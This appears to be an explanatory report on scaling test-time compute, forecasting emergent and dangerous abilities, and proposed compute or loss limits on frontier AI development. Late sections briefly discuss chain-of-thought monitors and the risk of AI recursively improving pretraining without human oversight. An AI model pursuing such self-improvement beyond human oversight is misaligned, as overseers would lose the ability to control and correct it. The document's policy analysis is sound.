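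Developers can spend test-time compute on longer reasoning, in which a model writes out more steps or revises its answer, or on many separate attempts, from which a program or another model picks one. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that developers pay for training once but pay for test-time compute on every question.

### An exchange rate from a board game

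*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) was an early study of the trade between training and test-time compute. It used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing itself and searches through possible continuations before each move. He then varied the size of the search during play on a 9 × 9 board, from 1 position to 512. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a network play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search.

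The result surprised Jones, who had thought that compute was worth much less at test time than in training. He reasoned afterwards that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

At this exchange rate, a developer could cut training compute to a tenth and search 15 times as much before each move. This saves 90 percent of the training compute but adds 14 times the compute the original network would have used in play. Total compute falls only if the original network would have used less than about 6 percent as much compute in play as in training (0.9 / 14 ≈ 0.06).

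### Why more attempts help

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

The table applies this to three problems of different difficulty.

| Attempts | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
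| 100 | almost 100% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 63% | 88% |

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured this average, which it calls coverage, on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, with up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults to repair, an open model from DeepSeek solved 15.9 percent with one attempt at each fault and 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 percent with one attempt. Several attempts by a cheap model could also cost less than one by an expensive model. The DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent of the faults with five attempts at each, for $10.80 in total, while GPT-4o solved 24 percent with one attempt at each, for $39.

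Coverage c often followed a scaling law:

−ln c ≈ a × k^(−b)

where a and b are positive constants for a given model and set of problems. Brown and colleagues noted that the fit was less exact than for training laws, and some curves departed from it clearly.

The power law is puzzling because the chance of failing on any one problem falls exponentially with more attempts, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced it to the mix of easy and hard problems. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, the problems still unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/k. If the share of problems with p below a small value x is proportional to x^b, the unsolved share falls as k^(−b). The exponent depends on how many very hard problems the set contains, so developers can't assume it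 will hold for a different set.

This explanation also gives a way to forecast with less compute. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated how single-attempt success rates vary across problems and calculated the exponent from that, rather than extending the coverage curve. On artificial data with a known exponent, their method needed 100 to 10,000 times less compute to reach the same accuracy.

### Choosing an answer

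Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but a user usually wants one answer. For a formal proof, a proof checker can find the right attempt, so higher coverage means more solved problems, but most questions have no such checker.

One common substitute is to choose the most frequent answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 5 percent of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 20 percent. In 100 attempts, the right answer will almost certainly appear, but the wrong one will appear about four times as often. Making more attempts increases the chance that this method chooses the wrong answer.

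Brown and colleagues found this limit with a Llama 3 model of 8 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems. Coverage rose from 82.9 percent with 100 attempts to 98.4 percent with 10,000. They chose among the answers by majority vote, by the score of a reward model (a model trained to judge answers) and by a combination of the two. Over the same range, the method that improved most raised the share of problems answered correctly only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

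A checker that makes mistakes sets a limit too. Suppose each attempt at a program is correct with probability p, and is wrong but passes the available tests with probability f. If the model keeps trying until something passes, the program it returns is correct with probability

p / (p + f)

This formula does not include the number of attempts, so with p at 10 percent and f at 5 percent, no amount of test-time compute can raise accuracy above 67 percent.

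In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took programs that had passed the standard HumanEval tests and ran a fuller set of tests on them. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the standard tests but failed the fuller set. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When faulty programs were assumed to do harm, the best number of attempts was often below 10, because the problems that need many attempts are usually the ones where a wrong program is most likely to pass the tests. A developer whose tests miss errors may gain more from better tests than from more attempts.

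### A longer answer or a larger model?

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared the two ways of using test-time compute on 500 MATH problems. They trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 to revise its own answers and used a reward model to choose among the results. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts.

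The model did best on easy problems when it used all its compute to revise one line of work, and on harder ones when it mixed revisions with fresh attempts. This makes sense if a first answer to an easy problem is usually close to right, while a hard problem may need a different approach. Choosing the mixture by difficulty matched the results of ordinary repeated attempts with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 64 answers instead of 256. When revising, the model also changed about 38 percent of its correct answers into wrong ones, so the researchers needed the selection step to recover them.

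They then asked whether a developer should use a model with 14 times the parameters instead. A model M times as large, trained on the same text, costs M times as much both to train and to run. For the same total, the small model can use its compute in use multiplied by

M + 3(M − 1) / R

where R is the number of tokens the model generates in use for each training token. The 3 is the ratio of training to use in operations per token. For M = 14, the three cases that Snell and colleagues tested work out as follows:

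| Tokens in use per training token (R) | Compute per answer for the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times as much |
| 0.79 | 63 times as much |
| 22 | 16 times as much |

When the models were used lightly, the small model usually did better on easy and medium problems. When they were used heavily, the larger model did better on all but the easier ones. On the hardest problems, extra test-time compute helped very little, and pretraining was a better use of compute. The comparison used the answer key to sort problems by difficulty and left the compute for sorting out of the totals. A product would have to estimate difficulty without the key, which would take additional compute.

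### Planning training and use together

Developers who overtrain small models to make them cheaper to serve already include use in their plans. Repeated attempts and RL make the calculation longer. A model's lifetime compute becomes roughly

6ND + R_L + 2NkU

where R_L is the compute for RL, k is the number of attempts at each question and U is the number of tokens the model would process if it made one attempt at each. A full budget would also include the cost of building a checker, which Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, counts as part of development.

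In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to study how to divide compute between pretraining and RL. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then trained some of them with RL on chess puzzles. The pretraining loss predicted how well a model would do after a given amount of RL. The best share of compute for RL grew with the compute budget, rising from 5 to 32 percent for a model with 20 million parameters.

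But RL mainly raised the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt. In all but the smallest model, it hardly changed the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, and more pretraining often raised that chance further than RL did. If this holds for language models, a developer who can check answers reliably and plans to use many attempts should put less of the budget into RL than one who needs the first answer to be right. Shen and colleagues also found that longer pretraining led to faster gains from RL in a language model trained on mathematics, but they did not test how to divide the budget between pretraining and RL in that model.

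For the number of attempts, the step from forecast to instruction took researchers only a few months. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) predicts success in k attempts from a model's parameters and training tokens. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, observed that this work forecasts how a given model will do without choosing which model to train. They made the choice by adding a term for attempts to DeepMind's formula and fixing a budget for training and another for use:

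L(N, D, k) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + G / k^γ

L is now the average of −ln of the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. The training budget fixes 6ND, and the budget for use fixes 2Nk, so a larger model gets both less text and fewer attempts. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero, as for DeepMind's formula, gives

αA / N^α = βB / D^β + γG / k^γ

The last term, which is new, means extra parameters have to bring a larger gain to justify the computation they add, so the best model is smaller and trains on more text.

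Roberts and colleagues fitted the law to 106 small models and tested it on eight simple tasks. On every task, the best overtrained model beat the best model trained with DeepMind's proportions. On LAMBADA, for example, a model with 37 million parameters scored 49.9 percent and one with 455 million scored 27.3 percent, with the same training budget and the same compute at the time of use. The smaller model trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and the larger on about 21, by the 6ND rule. The compute at the time of use was enough for about 27 attempts by the smaller model but only 2 by the larger. The advantage remained after further training on three of the tasks, though the best amount of overtraining fell slightly. Roberts and colleagues recommend that developers who know their test-time budget train a smaller model for longer, and they call the law a "blueprint" for this.

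That advice is riskier for a large product than the results suggest, because all the models had fewer than 1 billion parameters and the scores count a task as solved if any attempt is right. Emadi warns that developers can't base their choice on such a score unless the product can also pick out the right attempt. Without a good checker, making 27 attempts may help little more than making a few.

The formula 2Nk also leaves out the work of moving data in and out of memory. As a model writes, it stores information about every earlier token and reads it again for each new one. Smaller models need less of this storage, but the reduction is much smaller than the reduction in parameters. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that for 32,000 tokens the stored information takes 8 gigabytes in a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and 3.5 gigabytes in one with 0.6 billion. Small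 models therefore have less of an advantage in long reasoning than a count of operations suggests.

When Sadhukhan and colleagues accounted for memory use, they found that a developer using Qwen3 should move up to a model of about 14 billion parameters before using longer reasoning or more attempts. For another model family, the threshold was 7 billion. Developers who follow this approach can reach the same accuracy with as little as a third of the resources. The study compared finished models, so it does not show how long to train one, but it is good evidence against making a reasoning model as small as possible. The researchers also found that long answers need far fewer resources when a model reads only part of the stored information, so the best plan can change with the software.

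*FLOP-Efficient Training* (Amer, Dialameh and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping the model the same size and stopping its training early. The paper tested an early version of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, that had used 92 percent less training compute than the finished model. On HumanEval, the early version with eight attempts matched the finished model's score with one. With equal numbers of attempts, the finished model was better.

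Stopping training early saves compute overall only while use stays low. In one example from Amer and colleagues, a developer saves 60 percent of the compute for training on 3 trillion tokens but then uses eight times as much compute per answer. The extra compute cancels the saving after about 1.5 trillion tokens of use. This assumes that a training token takes six times as much compute as a token in use. With the usual ratio of three, the saving would be gone after only about 0.8 trillion tokens.

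These studies support using small models trained for a long time when answers are short, the models are used heavily and a reliable checker is available. None of the studies fits a single law that covers model size, data, RL and use, so a developer still has to combine results from different models and tasks.

### Gains that builders can't forecast

Extra attempts help much more on some tasks than on others. Brown and colleagues gave Pythia models 10,000 attempts at each problem. On MATH, the coverage of a model with 160 million parameters, meaning the share of problems it solved at least once, rose from 0.27 to 57 percent, though some of these successes may have been lucky guesses, since only the final answer counted. No Pythia model solved any of the problems in a competitive programming set. The best model size also depended on the task. With the same compute at the time of use, a Llama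 3 model with 8 billion parameters had higher coverage than one with 70 billion on three sets of mathematics problems, but the larger model was almost always better at competitive programming.

No method of using test-time compute is best everywhere. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) found this in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, which compared methods on eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on 500 MATH problems, but only with a method chosen to suit the model, the reward model and the difficulty of the problem.

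Longer reasoning can lower accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) finds that each additional stretch of reasoning tends to help less, and that models sometimes abandon a correct answer as they continue. Developers also can't count on a larger model to save money by reasoning more briefly. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* examines a model family in which larger models solved harder problems but showed little sign of needing fewer tokens for the problems they got right.

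## Do the laws predict dangerous abilities, or only the loss?

The scaling laws predict only the loss, which is the average penalty per token. Researchers can also forecast scores on some tests of ability, but usually only after they have chosen the test and weaker models have begun to pass it. This suits developers better than safety researchers. A developer deciding whether to pay for a larger model mainly needs confidence that it will be better overall, and can find out what it is good at after training it. A safety researcher wants to know beforehand whether the next model could, for example, break into computer systems, and can't learn that from a forecast of the loss.

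### A task with ten steps

Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model must get every step right to complete it. If the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^10. The loss on one step is −ln p, so this probability equals e^(−10 × loss). For illustration, the table uses an assumed loss per step that halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

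| Training compute | Loss per step (nats) | Average number of steps right | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 6.7 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 8.2 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 61% |

The loss follows an exact power law, and the number of correct steps rises gradually. But the smallest model would almost certainly complete none of 100 such tasks, while a model trained with 100 times the compute would complete about 14. On a chart of completed tasks, the ability seems to be absent at first and then to appear quickly.

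A researcher who had measured the loss per step in the two smallest models could have calculated the rest of the table, but only by knowing in advance that the task matters, how many steps it has and how to score each one. Steps in real tasks are also not independent, since a mistake can spoil the next step or the model can notice it and recover. And developers forecast the average loss over all kinds of text. Any one task makes up a tiny part of that text, so a model can get much better at it while the average hardly changes.

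### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues argued that scaling laws make large models a safer investment, but warned in the same paper that performance on some tasks can't be predicted. Later that year, Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it.

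GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, the exam-like test that DeepMind used to compare Chinchilla with Gopher, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

Even experts who had just trained a model could misjudge what more scale would do. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers thought the model's basic design might be the cause and suggested trying another. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same kind of design and about eight times as much compute.

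The amount of compute at which an ability appears is not fixed either. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and another Google model, both more than twice as large, had done little better than guessing. Wei and colleagues thought better training text might be one reason. A safety researcher who had estimated the threshold from the earlier models would have set it too high.

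Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answers for six of the tasks. The loss fell even among small models whose scores had not moved, but the researchers could not use it to predict when the scores would jump.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed for the BIG-bench tests appeared under two measures. One gives credit only if the answer matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model gives the right option the highest probability. Both work like the last column of the table above.

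The researchers then scored the same GPT-3 answers to arithmetic problems by how many digits were wrong, and the improvement with model size became smooth. When they used many more problems, they found that even the small models did slightly better than chance. They also created apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough measure.

These results show that many abilities develop gradually, but later work found jumps that remained under a different measure. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and school mathematics problems in both languages, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2 nats. For the two exams, the researchers also measured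 the probability the model gave to the right answer, which can rise gradually, and found the same threshold. The review *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that gradual measures smooth out some jumps but not others.

For dangerous abilities, an all-or-nothing measure is often the relevant one, because an attack on a computer system that gets nine of its ten steps right usually fails. A measure that gives partial credit can still provide early warning, but only if someone has thought of the danger and found a way to score partial success.

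### How well can researchers forecast test scores?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39 percent, as the loss fell. On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend, rose and then fell, or got worse. GPT-3 models had already shown this last pattern, with larger ones more likely to repeat common human falsehoods.

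The trends also depended on details of the experiment. On one question-answering test, changing the text used to measure the loss reversed which of two training datasets seemed better. A common-sense test gave an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another that offered more answer choices. The 39 percent figure therefore describes one set of experiments and is not a general rate. Lourie and colleagues suggest that better methods might make more tasks predictable.

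In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast partly because a researcher has to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2 percent and the most tempting wrong answer 1 percent. A larger model gives the right answer 4 percent and the wrong one 5 percent. The probability of the right answer has doubled, as a scaling law might predict, but the larger model now chooses the wrong answer.

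The effect was large on ARC Challenge, the set of science questions that Meta used for its Llama 3 forecast. For about 90 percent of the questions, the probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. When the researchers compared that probability with those of the other options, the correlation was above 0.75 for only 40 percent of the questions.

More recent forecasts have done better. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained 130 models at Apple and fitted a power law directly to the scores:

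−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of questions answered correctly, adjusted so that guessing counts as zero. C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each test. On 12 tests, the forecasts were off by 2 percentage points on average for models with up to 6.7 times more compute than those used in the fit. The largest error was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to predict a model's future scores from its past ones. On 66 tasks, its forecasts were off by about 2 points, compared with 3.6 points for fitted S-shaped curves.

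These errors are small enough for many decisions developers make. But Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curves only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. OpenAI similarly left the 15 hardest problems out of its forecast for GPT-4. The method can therefore predict how fast an ability will improve once it has appeared, but not when it will appear.

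Scores below 5 percent can matter a great deal for misuse. The model that completes the ten-step task 1.8 percent of the time would have an 84 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Someone trying to break into a computer system can usually see which attempt worked.

### Forecasting a jump from weaker models

The best evidence that researchers can predict a jump comes from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They compared the scores of 77 existing public models from 21 families. Three numbers per model accounted for about 97 percent of the variation in standard test scores. One of them, roughly a weighted average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80 percent on its own. Within each family, this general score rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute.

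They then used these numbers to forecast scores on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, which were unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, and two arithmetic tasks. For the first two, they fitted S-shaped curves to 47 models trained with no more than 8.4 × 10²² operations and tested the curves on 30 stronger models. For the arithmetic tasks, they used only models with a quarter of that compute or less. The curves often predicted where scores would start to rise sharply, even when the weaker models did only slightly better than chance. Forecasts from training compute alone were much worse.

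Ruan and colleagues also used weaker models to predict GPT-4's scores on two tests of AI agents, which have to take a series of actions. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1, and the forecasts for the emergent tasks held up. This seriously challenges the view that new abilities arrive without warning. Many of the jumps in 2022 looked sudden partly because researchers had only about five models to compare.

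The method still needs a test for the ability and some models that have started to succeed at it. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) points out that it also can't make predictions for a new model family until someone has run several of the family's models on the standard tests. That study instead forecasts the best agents' scores from release dates and public ratings. Outside safety researchers can use this approach even when companies keep their models' size and compute secret, but it assumes that progress continues at its past pace.

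### Abilities that OpenAI did not foresee

In November 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models, measured on the company's own code, and described what the models could do at each loss. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation at a loss of about 0.99. GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning at about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics.

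If these figures are in nats, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37 percent, and the model that did new mathematics gave it only 47 percent. Writing for OpenAI, Pachocki admitted that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those losses. He expects more transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them.

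This is strong evidence for the claim that builders gain more, because OpenAI had the data, the models and good reason to want such a forecast. It made the investment anyway because a lower loss had brought useful new abilities before. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would fall where on OpenAI's chart. Mowshowitz also questions how much of the leap in mathematics came from the lower loss, because many other things were improving at the same time.

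Reinforcement learning changes what a model can do without lowering its pretraining loss, so that loss can't account for those changes. In December, Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one score. The figures below come from the report in IT之家.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
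| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored below both reasoning models. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly equal losses scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A safety researcher who relied on loss alone would have missed most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

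### Warnings about particular dangers

Some researchers try to forecast particular abilities directly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one method, in which researchers give small models extra training on a task so that the ability appears in weaker models than it otherwise would. By measuring how much earlier the ability appears, they can estimate when it will appear without the extra training. The method has worked for models with up to four times as much compute as those studied, which gives about a year's warning at the historical rate of growth in compute.

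Other researchers look inside the network for a structure that forms before an ability appears in the model's answers. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports success with small models but acknowledges that most abilities of concern have no known precursor. Such a warning system is also hard to test at a leading developer, which trains each large model only once and so has no similar runs to compare.

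*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to forecast how much a model would help people cause harm. Experiments with human participants can take months, by which time newer models are out. The paper suggests relating older models' results in these experiments to their scores on public tests, then using a new model's scores to estimate the harm it could enable. This is still only a proposal, and it would need separate formulas for different dangers, since tests that predict biological risks may not predict the risk of cyberattacks.

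### Who gains more?

Scaling laws have so far helped developers more than safety researchers, mainly because developers can act on a forecast of average loss. If developers misjudge which abilities a model will have, they can also test it after training and find other uses for it. For a safety researcher, finding a dangerous ability after training may be too late, especially if the developer is already using the model internally.

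Safety researchers can still forecast known abilities for which good tests exist, and overall progress has been steadier than progress on single tasks. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. A government could use that trend to judge how soon it needs better safeguards, even without knowing which danger will come first.

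Developers need more than a forecast of the loss. GPT-4.5 improved about as much as the laws predicted, and OpenAI still withdrew it. Developers also want forecasts of particular abilities, and Schaeffer and colleagues list designing models and justifying expensive training runs among the uses for them, alongside regulation and safety. If researchers could predict that the next model will be able to find serious flaws in software, a government could prepare its defenses, and a developer could use the same prediction to raise money for the model.

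## Can the same measurements be used to slow development?

Governments and developers can use training compute and loss to set limits on AI development, but neither measure is reliable enough alone. Legislators chose compute first, and in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a shared limit based on loss. Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 study showed developers how to lower the loss, replied for Anthropic that such a limit could push developers toward less safe methods.

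### Thresholds on training compute

Compute is a convenient measure for lawmakers because developers know roughly how much a training run will use before it starts. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define frontier models, whose developers must meet safety requirements.

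A fixed threshold covers less as training methods improve. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations, pairing text collections and model recipes from different years between 2019 and 2025. At that budget, better text made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the compute needed in 2019 to get the same test scores. The experiments were small and the tests fairly easy, but some estimates of the gains for larger models are higher. If methods improve sixfold a year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two.

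Reinforcement learning (RL) weakens the threshold further because it can add a lot of ability for little compute, at least at first. DeepSeek's RL for R1-Zero took less than 4 percent as much compute as its pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and RL.

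Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. 机器之心 reports that the company has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. With sixfold gains each year, this change would offset only about 15 months of progress. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ operations, while using much more compute on experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning.

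### Pachocki's proposal

Loss depends on methods as well as compute, so a developer can't get around a limit on loss by training more efficiently. On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, which are the models after pretraining. OpenAI had measured it on part of its own code that it kept out of training. The second column below assumes he used natural logarithms.

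| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

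Pachocki argues that loss stays informative for longer than other tests. By the time of GPT-4, models had largely solved the tests from GPT-3's time, but OpenAI has tracked loss throughout. He also thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better pretraining. If so, a limit on loss would give some protection against dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

Pachocki mainly worries that AI will soon find much better ways to pretrain AI. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when one model suddenly began to solve important problems. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Boaz Barak, also at OpenAI, described a loop in which clever ideas lower the loss and models with a lower loss are better at finding clever ideas. Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and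 monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on a concrete advance in monitoring that they must achieve before crossing it. One example is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's chain of thought for signs of bad behavior. Further limits would follow. He also wants shared rules for evaluating such models and for finding faults in their safety cases (the arguments that they are safe to use) before anyone first uses the models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he named no date and no value for the first limit.

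Pachocki listed several drawbacks himself, including that developers train and test their models on different text, which makes their losses hard to compare. Microsoft soon got around this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code, with OpenAI's permission. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures are directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called this a special case and suggested that developers with different tokenizers report the loss per byte of text. For example, a model with a loss of 0.8 nats per token and an average of 4 bytes per token has the same loss per byte, 0.2 nats, as a model with a loss of 1.0 nats per token and an average of 5 bytes per token.

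Loss also does not correspond to any task that people care about, and it leaves out improvements from outside pretraining, such as chain-of-thought reasoning.

The final drawback is that nobody knows the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code, so it is hard to judge how far away a limit is. Suppose developers set the limit at 0.70 and the best model is at 0.76. If the irreducible loss is 0.30, reaching the limit removes 13 percent of the reducible loss and takes about 2.2 times the compute. If it is 0.60, reaching the limit removes 38 percent and takes about 14 times the compute. These compute figures are only illustrative, because they use the exponent of 0.178 from Epoch AI's refit of DeepMind's formula, and that exponent was fitted to other text. Pachocki expects small reductions in loss to bring larger gains in ability near the irreducible loss, so equal steps between limits would not be equally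 safe.

Scaling laws would make a loss limit easier to follow. The open project Marin predicted the loss of a large run to within 0.2 percent, which is about 0.0014 at a loss of 0.70. A developer with a forecast this accurate would usually know before training whether a model would cross the limit. It could also use the forecast to stop just short of the limit with as little compute as possible.

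### Why did OpenAI's loss fall faster in 2026?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of the curve two days after Pachocki's proposal. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models, leaving out the company's newest unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

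The unreleased model had a loss of 0.732, according to 机器之心. At the faster pace, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the earlier pace, reaching those levels would take about 17 and 28 months. So whether developers have a few months or a few years to agree on a limit depends largely on why the loss began to fall faster and whether the cause will last.

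OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation, though AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. This explanation fits the earlier history, since the loss hardly fell while the company was putting much of its effort into reasoning and RL. Some of the steep fall may come from the company's return to pretraining after a pause, in which case the pace could slow again.

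The way the curve was measured may explain part of the change. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the curve does not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o in 2024. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so the switch could have hidden some progress and made the earlier line look too flat. It can't explain a steep fall that began in 2026. Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had little held-out data.

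Anthropic's own curve, which Kaplan published on December 4, offers a partial check. Anthropic measures loss on different text and in different units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. These figures come from 机器之心:

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
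| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.02 a year up to April 2026 and by about 0.04 a year from then to November. Even that increase may overstate the acceleration, because the latest data points are for unreleased models and most of the earlier ones are for released products. Pretraining progress has therefore probably sped up, but a sevenfold acceleration looks specific to OpenAI.

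Faster improvement in loss has not brought an equal acceleration in test scores. METR estimated that OpenAI's loss plausibly began improving about 4 to 10 times faster, but found no acceleration of that size in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In 2024, the best ECI scores began to rise much faster while OpenAI's loss stayed nearly flat.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan agreed with Pachocki that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he welcomed the data. But he thought using loss as a limit had serious drawbacks. His comparison of OpenAI's models showed that o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o at almost the same loss, and more capable than GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound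 on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

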